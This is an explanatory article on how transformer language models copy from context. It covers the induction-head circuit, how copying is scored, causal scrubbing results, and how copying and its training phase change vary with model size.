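# In-context copying in language models of different sizes, from small models to tens of billions of parameters

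## Copying from context: the task and the two-head circuit

In-context copying is the ability of a language model to continue a text by repeating something from earlier in it, such as a surname, a variable name in a program or a whole sentence. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Copying helps with this because most texts repeat themselves. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced the ability in models with at most two layers to pairs of components working together. They called the component that does the copying an "induction head". Researchers have since looked for the same components in models with tens of billions of parameters, but it is much less clear how far the small-model account holds there.

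Models read text as tokens, which are often pieces of words and come from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The surname Dursley, from the first Harry Potter novel, is rare enough to need several tokens. The tokenizer in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, splits it into [D][urs][ley].

When the name first appears, a model that has just read [D] has little basis for predicting the next token, because many words and names begin that way. The second time, the model can copy the next token from the earlier text. It has to find the earlier [D] and raise the probability of the token after it, [urs]. It then has to do the same to get from [urs] to [ley]. For any two tokens A and B, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The token just read, A, is the prefix, and B, which followed it last time, is the suffix.

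The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works for names that never occurred in the training data. But it can also predict the wrong token. In the novel's opening paragraph, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then, for the first time, before "Potter". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a model that has learned to copy does worse on that "Potter" than it did earlier in training, because it now predicts [D].

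### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the text through a stack of layers. Every position in the text has a running total, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer reads from this total and adds its own result to it. In simplified form, the equation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for one layer is:

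new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Each component adds its output to a running sum at each position, so a later component can use information that an earlier one left there, and a researcher can ask what any single component contributed.

The attention part is the only place where information moves between positions. It consists of attention heads that work side by side. At position i, a head computes a query q(i) from the residual stream and compares it with a key k(j) from every position j up to and including i. It turns the comparisons into weights A(i, j) that add up to 1:

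A(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i)·k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the key, and the softmax makes the weights, which are the head's attention, positive and sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values at each position, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

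MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply a non-linear function to each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its parameter count. In Olsson and colleagues' main series, the smallest model has 13 million parameters (excluding embeddings), 4 layers and 32 heads, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 1,600 heads.

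After the last layer, the model converts the total into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, and 10.8 nats for a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens.

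"In-context learning" has two meanings. Most people use it for learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as a few English words with their French translations, followed by an English word alone. Olsson and colleagues use it in a broader sense, for the fall in loss as the context grows longer. They measure this as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. In their trained models with more than one layer, the loss is about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, which corresponds to about one and a half times the probability on the right token. Copying repeated names lowers the loss late in a text almost by definition. It is much harder to show whether copying also explains how a model picks up a translation task from three examples.

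### What one layer can copy

Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their models. Without them, and with each head's attention held fixed, every path from token to logit is a chain of matrix multiplications, so the team could multiply out each chain to see what the path does. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. A model with one layer can also learn what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form [source] … [current] → [next], where the head attends from the current token to an earlier source token and uses it to adjust the prediction.

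One-layer models do copy, and by the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying heads. But when the model has just read the second [D], a head can single out the earlier [urs] only if training has already made [urs] a plausible successor of [D]. This is because the key at [urs] comes from that token and its position, and contains no information about the [D] before it. The head can easily attend to the earlier [D], since the two tokens match, but the value it collects there comes from [D] alone and doesn't include [urs].

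A learned guess can be good enough for familiar fragments. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that specialise in names that the tokenizer keeps whole after a space but splits elsewhere. At the token [R], such a head attends back to [ Ralph] and raises the logit of [alph]. The model has no such learned association for a string of random tokens.

Skip-trigrams have another weakness. Where a head attends depends on both the source token and the current token, but what it then predicts depends only on the source token. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors.

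### The circuit, step by step

Adding a second layer solves this problem because a head in the first layer can provide the missing information before the second layer needs it. Suppose the first [D][urs][ley] is at positions 11, 12 and 13, and the second [D] is at position 51.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At position 12, it copies [D] from position 11 into the residual stream, using a part of the space that the token's own embedding doesn't use. Position 12 now holds both its own token, [urs], and the token before it, [D].

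In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 51 from the current token, [D]. It computes its keys from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 12 represents [D]. Because this key matches the query, the head puts nearly all its attention on position 12. The query-key part of the head does this matching, which determines where the head attends.

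The output-value part of the head takes the value at position 12, which comes from the token [urs], and raises the logit of [urs], so the model predicts it. When the model then reads [urs] at position 52, the same two heads copy [ley] from position 13. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first position of the text and adds almost nothing to the output.

In symbols, let t(i) be the vector that marks which token stands at position i. The induction head's attention score from i to j then contains the term

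t(i)ᵀ W t(j−1)

where W is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, the product of the embeddings, the previous-token head's output-value weights and the induction head's query-key weights. The shift from j to j−1 is the work of the previous-token head. If the largest entries of W lie on its diagonal, the head matches equal tokens. A similar table, M, gives the effect on the logits, M t(j), and large diagonal entries there mean copying.

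Elhage and colleagues checked both tables by computing their eigenvalues. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own score, and a random matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For all the induction heads in their two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive. The team did not treat this as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it ought to copy. However, the heads' behaviour agreed with the weights, as they attended to the expected positions on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times.

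The circuit needs at least one previous-token head feeding one induction head, and trained models often have more. After publication, the team found a bug in the code behind one of its diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on images of handwritten characters with random labels. The task was to repeat the label of the matching character. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Three heads in the first layer acted as previous-token heads, and any one of them alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

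Olsson and colleagues report evidence in GPT-2 for a second kind of induction head, which shows the same outward behavior but works differently. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, adds a code for each position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second [D] to the first and copies its position, 11. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to 12. The earlier head changes the induction head's query, whereas in the two-layer models it changes the keys. Anthropic's models could not use this method because they keep position codes out of the residual stream.

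### Two definitions

"Induction head" has consequently come to mean two things. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher after six months of interpretability work at Redwood, distinguishes them. The mechanistic definition refers to a known set of paths through the weights, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys and a later head matches and copies. The behavioural definition depends only on how a head acts on repeated random tokens, regardless of the mechanism.

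Olsson and colleagues introduced the behavioural version to study large models. MLP layers break the chain of multiplications that makes small models interpretable, and dozens of layers create a vast number of possible paths. The team could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. It is easier to run a few random sequences through a model and record the attention. Tom Lieberum used the behavioural criterion to find likely induction heads in public models of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

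The test uses random tokens because, on ordinary text, a simple copying head might attend to the right word just because that word is plausible there. Plausibility doesn't help predict the next token in a random sequence, so once the sequence repeats, looking up what followed the current token the first time is one of the few methods that still work.

The test yields two scores. The prefix matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token induction would predict. For a random sequence of n tokens that occurs twice in a row, each position i in the second copy has one target, the position after the earlier occurrence of the same token:

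prefix matching score = (1/n) × the sum of A(i, i−n+1) for i = n+1 to 2n

The sequence X Y Z X Y Z consists of three random tokens, repeated once. Position 4 holds the second X. The first X was at position 1, so its target is position 2, which holds Y. The target of position 5 is position 3, and the target of position 6 is position 4. The table shows how strongly four hypothetical heads attend to these targets.

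| Head | From 4 to 2 | From 5 to 3 | From 6 to 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good induction head | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A head that attends uniformly | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| A perfect previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform head spreads its attention evenly over all available positions, four, then five, then six, and scores 0.21 without matching anything. This baseline shrinks as the sequence grows. It is about 0.03 for 25 tokens in two copies, so a score of 0.2 is about chance level in the toy example but well above chance in a realistic test. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 random tokens, preceded by a start-of-text marker, and averaged the results over ten such sequences.

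The copying score measures how far a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. The recipe takes the head's direct effect on the logits, subtracts the mean, and sets everything negative to zero, so that only increases remain. If s is the attended token's share of the total increase over the tokens in the sample, then

copying score = 2s − 1

which runs from −1, when only other tokens gain, to 1, when only the attended token does. (The paper's appendix puts the upper limit of the raw ratio at 0.5, which a plain share would not have. The end points after rescaling are the same.) Suppose a head attends to Y and adds 0, 5 and 4 to the logits of X, Y and Z. The mean is 3, the remaining increases are 0, 2 and 1, Y's share is two thirds, and the score is 0.33.

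An induction head needs to do well on both scores. Copying heads in a one-layer model can have a high copying score, but their attention does not follow the repetition. In small attention-only models, where the weights can also be analyzed directly, the two scores agree well with that analysis.

### What the behavioural definition leaves out

High scores on both measures do not show how a head finds its target. It could be reading keys that a previous-token head prepared, shifting a position code as in GPT-2, or using a mechanism nobody has described. *Some common confusion about induction heads* says that the two-head mechanism is already incomplete in a two-layer model, and that it would be very optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its attention on random tokens.

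The scores also don't establish what the head does on ordinary text. The essay suggests that some heads may process natural language in complicated ways and fall back on induction only when the tokens are random. Some evidence supports this. Four heads in GPT-2 rank in the top tenth on both scores, yet on natural sentences they play two different roles in a circuit that completes a sentence with a name. Olsson and colleagues also found high-scoring heads that help with translation by attending to the word that comes next in the other language, which no test on random tokens would have revealed.

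The test can also give low scores to heads that depend heavily on distant context. In a comment under the essay, its author describes such heads in the smallest GPT-2, and what they do is unknown. So a count of induction heads in a large model shows only how many heads can copy under artificial conditions. The count is useful for finding candidates, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles a novel or a program.

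### How much the simple rule explains

If the two-head account were complete anywhere, it should be in two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a direct check in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His team overwrote a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head altogether:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the idealised pattern) / (loss without the head − loss of the intact model)

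For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the team substituted a simple rule that attends to the token after an exact match, or to the first token of the text if there is no match. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered a further 10%. About a quarter of what the head's attention contributes remained unexplained.

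Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the circuit more strictly, on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The method takes every path that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis and replaces its activations with those from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should not change. The researchers looked only at positions where the last token was of a kind that makes copying helpful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 at these positions, and giving its two induction heads unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213. If the simple circuit fully explained what these heads do, keeping only the inputs it uses would recover the whole difference of 0.053. Restricting the values to the attended token's own embedding recovered 90% of it, restricting the keys to the previous-token head recovered 79%, and restricting the queries to the current token's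 embedding recovered only 51%. All three restrictions together recovered 35%.

Scherlis's 65% and this 35% are consistent with each other. Scherlis's team replaced only a head's attention pattern, while the scrubbing test also limits the information the head uses to compute its queries, keys and values.

Looser hypotheses did better. Allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 62%, and letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. The second gain fits the 10% that Scherlis's team got from longer matches. At the second [urs], the [D] before it also matches, and the head probably responds more strongly as a result. The best version reached 91%, but only by leaving four first-layer heads free to do whatever they normally do, so the figure overstates how much it explains. A more specific version, which treats three of those heads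 as attending only to the current token when they feed the queries, reached 86%. *Some common confusion about induction heads* considers these results and leaves open whether the two-head account of this sixteen-head model is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

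## Loss and accuracy on repeated text at different model sizes

A researcher can measure copying by giving a model a text that repeats itself and recording how well the model predicts the repetition. This is the easiest way to compare a small model with a large one, because the method works the same way at every size. It only measures the model's predictions, so it doesn't show which components do the copying.

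### The Harry Potter test

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested copying in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They joined 11 copies of a 1,463-character passage from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and measured the loss on the result. A model that can't copy has to predict every copy from scratch, so a low loss mostly reflects copying. The models ranged over about three orders of magnitude in size, up to roughly a billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens.

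The team mainly wanted to know what happens when some of the training text is repeated many times, and copying was only part of the study. The control models were trained only on unique text. For the other models, a fixed share of the training tokens, such as 3%, 10% or 50%, came from a small sample that was repeated many times.

Plotted against size, the control models' loss on the copying test gives a curve that the team calls "relatively well behaved". The team fitted no formula to it, because it was not obvious how to extend the curve beyond the sizes it had trained. The curve therefore gives no forecast for 13 or 70 billion parameters, but it does work as a ruler. Let f(N) be the loss of a control model with N parameters. If some other model has a loss of L, its effective size is the N* for which

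f(N*) = L

If a model with 300 million parameters copies only as well as a control model with 100 million, its effective size is 100 million, a threefold reduction. The same method works for loss on ordinary text. In one of the team's runs, 10% of the training tokens for a model with 800 million parameters came from a sample repeated about 100 times, and the model's loss was nearly as high as that of a control model with 340 million.

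Effective size can exaggerate a difference in loss where the control curve is flat. Models of very different sizes have almost the same loss there, so a small rise in loss translates to a large drop in effective size.

### How repeated training text damages copying

Training on 3% repeated text, at the most harmful number of repetitions, reduced the effective size of models of several sizes by up to a factor of 3 on the copying test, but by at most a factor of 1.15 on ordinary held-out text. For most models, loss fell slightly with each further copy of the passage, but a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated text did not improve at all. Shortening the passage to 125 characters did not help, so its length was not the problem.

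Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the repeated text uses up capacity, and they give some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises a repeated tenth of its training text perfectly, but predicts the rest only as well as the smaller one. Its average training loss is then

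0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even if it halves the model's effective size. The arithmetic doesn't explain why copying should degrade more than other abilities.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much training on 3% repeated text reduced effective model size, as measured by prefix matching scores. It reports an average reduction of 32% and a factor of 1.47, which agree because dividing by 1.47 leaves 68%, but it gives "2x" in the running text. By any of these figures, repeated text harmed prefix matching more than general prediction but less than copying. In the most extreme case, a model with 1.5 million parameters trained on 50% repeated text lost the ability to copy the passage altogether. Its effective size was 30,000 parameters on ordinary text and 2,000 on prefix matching.

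If induction heads do the copying, it makes sense that copying and prefix matching decline together. But training on repeated text changes the whole model, and the extra damage to prefix matching appeared only when the share of repeated text was fairly low. The team also traced the contributions of individual heads in a two-layer model and found no clear evidence that the induction head had weakened or that other heads were interfering with it.

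### Probabilities on single names

The paper also reports probabilities for pieces of names in the Harry Potter passage, from attention-only models with one and two layers.

| Layers | Token to predict | Where | Control model | Model trained on repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ters] after [Pot] | Last three appearances of "Potters" | Over 97% | Under 4% |
| 2 | [ley] after [D][urs] | Second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
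| 2 | [leys] after [D][urs] | Second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| 2 | [ley] after [ un][D][urs] | "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

The one-layer model has no induction heads, yet it can assign 97% probability to a repeated name using a skip-trigram. A high probability on a repeated name therefore does not show that a model has an induction head.

The 44% on [leys] is lower partly because the earlier text gives conflicting evidence. "Dursley" has already appeared three times and "Dursleys" once, so [urs] has been followed by both [ley] and [leys]. The paper treats this as an example of fuzzy copying, although an exact copy was also available. "unDursleyish" is a better example because the name appears inside a new word, though [ley] after [urs] is still an exact match. The loss on that [ley] is 0.39 nats in the control model and 5.5 nats in the other.

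The team picked these examples because the differences are large. Elsewhere in the passage, the two-layer model trained on repeated text sometimes did slightly better on names than the control. All four rows come from tiny models, so they show copying at the small end of the range but not how it changes with size.

### A gain that hardly changes with size

Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain almost no more from a long context than small ones do, though they might be expected to gain more if they copied much better. Loss falls by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and the 500th token, and the fall is nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The gains also varied only slightly between models when the team compared various earlier positions with the last token of an 8,192-token context. Around the 100th token, small models improve very slightly faster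 than large ones.

Large models predict better than small models at every position. Most of this advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and after that the gap stays roughly the same. The team suggests that this may partly be because large models store more information about the world and so need less from the text.

The later gain of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve when the loss starts lower. As an invented example, suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.5 to 3.1 nats and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.1. Both models' typical probability on the right token grows by the same factor, but the small model's rises from 3.0% to 4.5% and the large model's from 8.2% to 12.2%. The large model has already used the easier clues, so its improvement has to come from harder ones.

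This score is hard to interpret as a measure of copying because it averages over all tokens in ordinary text, many of which do not repeat earlier text. The result could arise if models of all sizes copied equally well, or if large models copied better but gained less from other uses of context, such as working out the topic, which they may have largely done by the tenth token.

Copying also lowers the loss less on names that a model can already predict. If a model gives the next token of a name a probability of 0.9 on the name's first occurrence, perfect copying later lowers the loss on that token by only 0.1 nats. If the initial probability is 0.001, perfect copying lowers the loss by 6.9 nats. A large model could therefore have a better copying mechanism and still benefit less from it.

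### Copying or remembering

This makes Harry Potter a poor test for large models. About a third of the training data for Hernandez and colleagues' models was internet books, so even their control models may have seen the name "Dursley" during training. This problem affects comparisons across sizes more than comparisons between two models of the same size, because larger models generally memorise more, whereas models of the same size had similar chances to learn the name.

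*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as extensively as the researchers' worst-case estimates. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which discusses this work, reports that Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening. Such a model can predict most of the opening passage before seeing any of it repeated, so a low loss on the eleventh copy would be very weak evidence of copying from context.

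Comparing the first and second appearances of a name helps only if the model predicts the first one badly. Text that no model could have memorised is a better solution.

### Arbitrary nouns and random tokens

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, did this with Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. They tested eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In their short story, Mary reads a list of three arbitrary nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", takes a coffee break and reads the list again. The score for each noun is

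repeat loss change = 1 − (loss on the second appearance / loss on the first)

A score of 0% means that the first list didn't help, and 100% means that the model predicts the repeated noun with certainty. All the models above 31 million parameters came close to 100%, and the two smallest reached around 80%. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, the score stayed below 10%, so the repeated nouns weren't easier to predict just because more text came before them.

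The smaller models copied more accurately once part of the list had been repeated. The 70-million-parameter model scored 62% on the first noun of the second list and 95% on the last. At the end of training, the two smallest models still copied concrete nouns better than abstract ones, while this difference had almost disappeared in larger models.

The task is easy in one respect, because the story includes the clue that Mary "read the list again". In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) removed this clue. They gave ten Pythia models and four Llama models strings of random tokens, mostly whole words. Each string contained a random prefix, a target token, some unrelated tokens and then the prefix again. A model passed if its most probable next token was the target. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 strings that each model passed, with ten unrelated tokens between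 the target and the repeated prefix.

| Model | 1-token prefix | 2-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.8 | 21.8 | 51.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 69.4 | 91.3 | 99.3 |
| Pythia 1B | 73.7 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.6 | 88.4 | 99.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 82.2 | 97.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.3 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
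| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

Copying improves most between 160 and 410 million parameters. From 410 million parameters up, every model copies almost perfectly after a ten-token prefix, so this version of the task can't distinguish a model of 410 million parameters from one of 12 billion. Shorter prefixes still separate the models, but larger models don't always do better. With a one-token prefix, Pythia 2.8B does worse than Pythia 410M.

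A strict [A][B] … [A] → [B] rule would do equally well in all three columns, because the token just before the target is repeated in each. The models clearly use more of the preceding text than that, as the two-layer model in the causal scrubbing study did. This makes sense for ordinary text, where a single repeated word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. A low score in the first column therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is unable to copy. Llama 3.1 8B scores 92.0% there, while its Instruct version, which has the same number of parameters but has had further training to follow instructions, scores 39.6%. With two tokens to match, the Instruct version scores 96.9%.

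The smallest Pythia models look much better in the noun test than in this one, partly because loss improves when the right token rises from very unlikely to second place, whereas accuracy does not. The noun test's announced repetition and natural story probably help too. The accuracy table alone therefore doesn't show that copying first appears at 410 million parameters.

Niu and colleagues also varied how common the tokens were. They estimated a token's frequency from its number in the tokenizer, which builds common pieces first. In every Pythia model of 410 million parameters or more, accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer, by a similar amount at each size. This contradicts the claim that models copy equally well whatever A and B are. The measure of frequency is rough, though, and tokens with high numbers may differ in other ways from the whole words that the models copied best. A rare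 name like "Dursley" can consist of fairly common pieces, so the result doesn't directly predict how well a model will copy it.

In a harder version of the task, the prefix has ten shared tokens, then ten unrelated filler tokens that differ between the two appearances, then one last shared token before the target. Pythia 410M passed 45.2% of the strings, Pythia 12B 70.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 93.7%. The larger models have a clear advantage here that the simple task doesn't show. But Pythia 2.8B is again an exception to the size order, this time scoring higher than Pythia 12B, at 76.1%. The Llama models also differ from Pythia in design and training data, so their lead can't be attributed to size.

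Few other published size sweeps use text that the models cannot have memorised, and there seems to be no comparable sweep for the Qwen family. Even fewer sweeps use invented names in ordinary prose. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) tested models of three sizes on invented words and found that the influence of earlier words weakened as model size and training increased, but these were tiny models built to study how children learn words. Above 13 billion parameters, there is a loss curve for Llama-2-70B, and *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) report tests in which the strongest models fail to copy long repetitive strings. Neither kind of evidence is a substitute for testing a series of models on the same invented names.

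### When memory and context disagree

Memory can also hide copying by supplying a different answer. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a word's appearance in the context raises its logit later. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and checked the trends in Pythia.

One kind of prompt put a false statement before a question, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". Here the copying rule applies exactly and predicts "Munich". The false statement raised the logit of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model but only by 2.30 in the largest. In another kind, a random word came first, as in "Calculator. The capital of Germany is". The logit of that word rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and by 1.97 in the largest. The fitted curves have the form

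E(N) = a × N^b

where E is the increase in the logit and N the number of parameters. With b = −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words, a tenfold larger model has about half the pull towards the false answer and about 1.6 times the pull towards the random word. Pythia shows the same two directions.

Kukreja and colleagues interpret this to mean that copying and filtering both grow stronger with size. In their account, filtering outweighs copying when the context contains a claim that the model can compare with what it learned in training, and a random word contains no such claim. This is plausible, but the experiment measures only outputs. The random-word test is also a poor test of induction because it has no repeated prefix for an induction head to match. It measures a general tendency to predict words already in the context, and an increase in that tendency doesn't show that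 induction heads have become stronger.

The weaker pull of false statements fits a broader comparison of 31 models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). Larger models tended to prefer the memorised answer to a contradictory one in the context. Results differed greatly between model families, and rewording the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. This preference may not mean that larger models are worse at copying, since a model that answers "Berlin" after reading "Munich" may still be fully able to copy an unfamiliar city name.

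## How copying heads form during training, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

To find out which heads do the copying, Olsson and colleagues saved models of up to 13 billion parameters at many points during training and checked whether each model's copying heads appeared just when its predictions started to benefit from context.

### Thirty-four models

The study covers 34 models, with one training run each. Most are small, with one to six layers, and come in versions with and without MLP layers. The team trained these on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, 200 in all. The other six are larger "full-scale" models, all with MLP layers.

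| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 32 | 15 |
| 42 million | 6 | 72 | 15 |
| 200 million | 10 | 200 | 15 |
| 810 million | 16 | 512 | 15 |
| 2.7 billion | 24 | 1,152 | 15 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 | 14 |

The full-scale snapshots are much sparser, because the team saved one each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot is at 2.1 billion tokens, and the next one in the four smaller models is at about 4.3 billion. Even a gradual change between the two would look sudden.

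The team also switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times, but only in small models. A larger model has more heads to test and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model. The evidence for larger models therefore comes from observing the heads as they form, without switching them off.

### The phase change

Early in training, every model with more than one layer goes through what Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. Before it, predictions largely stop improving after about 50 tokens of context, and loss is less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. During the phase change, this difference grows to about 0.4 nats, where it stays for the rest of training. The prefix matching scores of some heads rise abruptly in the same period.

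When copying heads form, even the ordinary training curve shows a bump, where the loss briefly falls faster than it did just before. Most skills, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to show up in an average over all text, so the bump suggests that the model's behaviour has changed across much of the text.

To see what had changed, the team recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to draw each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The paths turn sharply during the phase change, except in the one-layer model, which also has no bump or induction heads.

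The paper puts the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the large models, perhaps 1–2% of the way through their training, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the training schedule may have influenced the exact timing in the small models. But the schedule can't explain the phase change itself, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and didn't go through the change. Small models trained only on books also went through it.

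### Where in the network the heads form

In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the network. Lieberum's search of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward, so their position varies among larger models.

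A head in the last layer can influence the prediction only by adding to the logits directly, whereas dozens of later layers can use or alter the output of a head near the start of a 40-layer model. One head in layer 7 of the 13-billion-parameter model, which helps with translation, has a prefix matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. The team suspects that later layers process its output further. The copying score ignores such indirect effects, so it may understate what early heads contribute.

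### Moving the phase change with smeared keys

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning or only coincide with it, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. If the heads cause the improvement, it should come earlier with this change and should also appear in one-layer models.

In an ordinary first layer, the key at [urs] contains nothing about the preceding [D]. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position j with the key at the position before:

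new k(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

Here α is a number the head learns in training, and σ maps it to a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0.1, the key at [urs] is 10% [urs] and 90% [D]. When [D] appears again, the head can match this key directly. The value at that position still comes from [urs] alone, so the head copies [urs]. This copying therefore takes one head instead of two, with no previous-token head.

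As predicted, the one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, which an ordinary one-layer model never does, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, the team would have expected only part of the improvement to come earlier.

Barez and colleagues point out that this experiment tests whether the ability arose because the head formed, which ablation can't do. Removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point.

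The experiment may not isolate the effect of copying, because smeared keys let a head respond to any pair of neighbouring tokens, which could also help with other predictions. The team presents results only for one- and two-layer models, and concludes that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. A larger model could have this mechanism and several others. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later introduced a design based on a similar idea and proved that it lets a single head in a single layer perform induction. The proof confirms the reasoning behind smeared keys, but does not show what ordinary large models learn.

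### The argument by continuity

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence, including the ablations, separately for each type of model. In-context learning here means the decrease in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
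| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The smeared-key experiment on its own gets a "medium" for small models and a "weak" for large ones.

For large models, the team argues from continuity with small ones. Models of all sizes go through the phase change, gain about the same amount from it, follow similar paths in the two-dimensional plot and form induction heads. If a different mechanism took over at some size, the team would expect a sign of it somewhere in these measurements, but they see none. The simplest explanation is that large models work in the same way as small ones.

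The measurements limit this argument. Two different mechanisms could produce similar losses and similar paths in the plot, and prefix matching scores don't measure how much a head contributes. The models also differ somewhat by size. Besides the shift in depth, those with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match a prefix but lower the probability of the token they attend to.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns composition in general, and they consider this the most compelling alternative explanation. Composition means that a head in one layer uses what a head in an earlier layer wrote. Induction heads depend on it, so they would form alongside many other composing heads. A small model has few heads for anything besides induction, but a model with 1,600 heads could have a wide variety. Above some size, these other heads together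 might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and all the curves would look the same.

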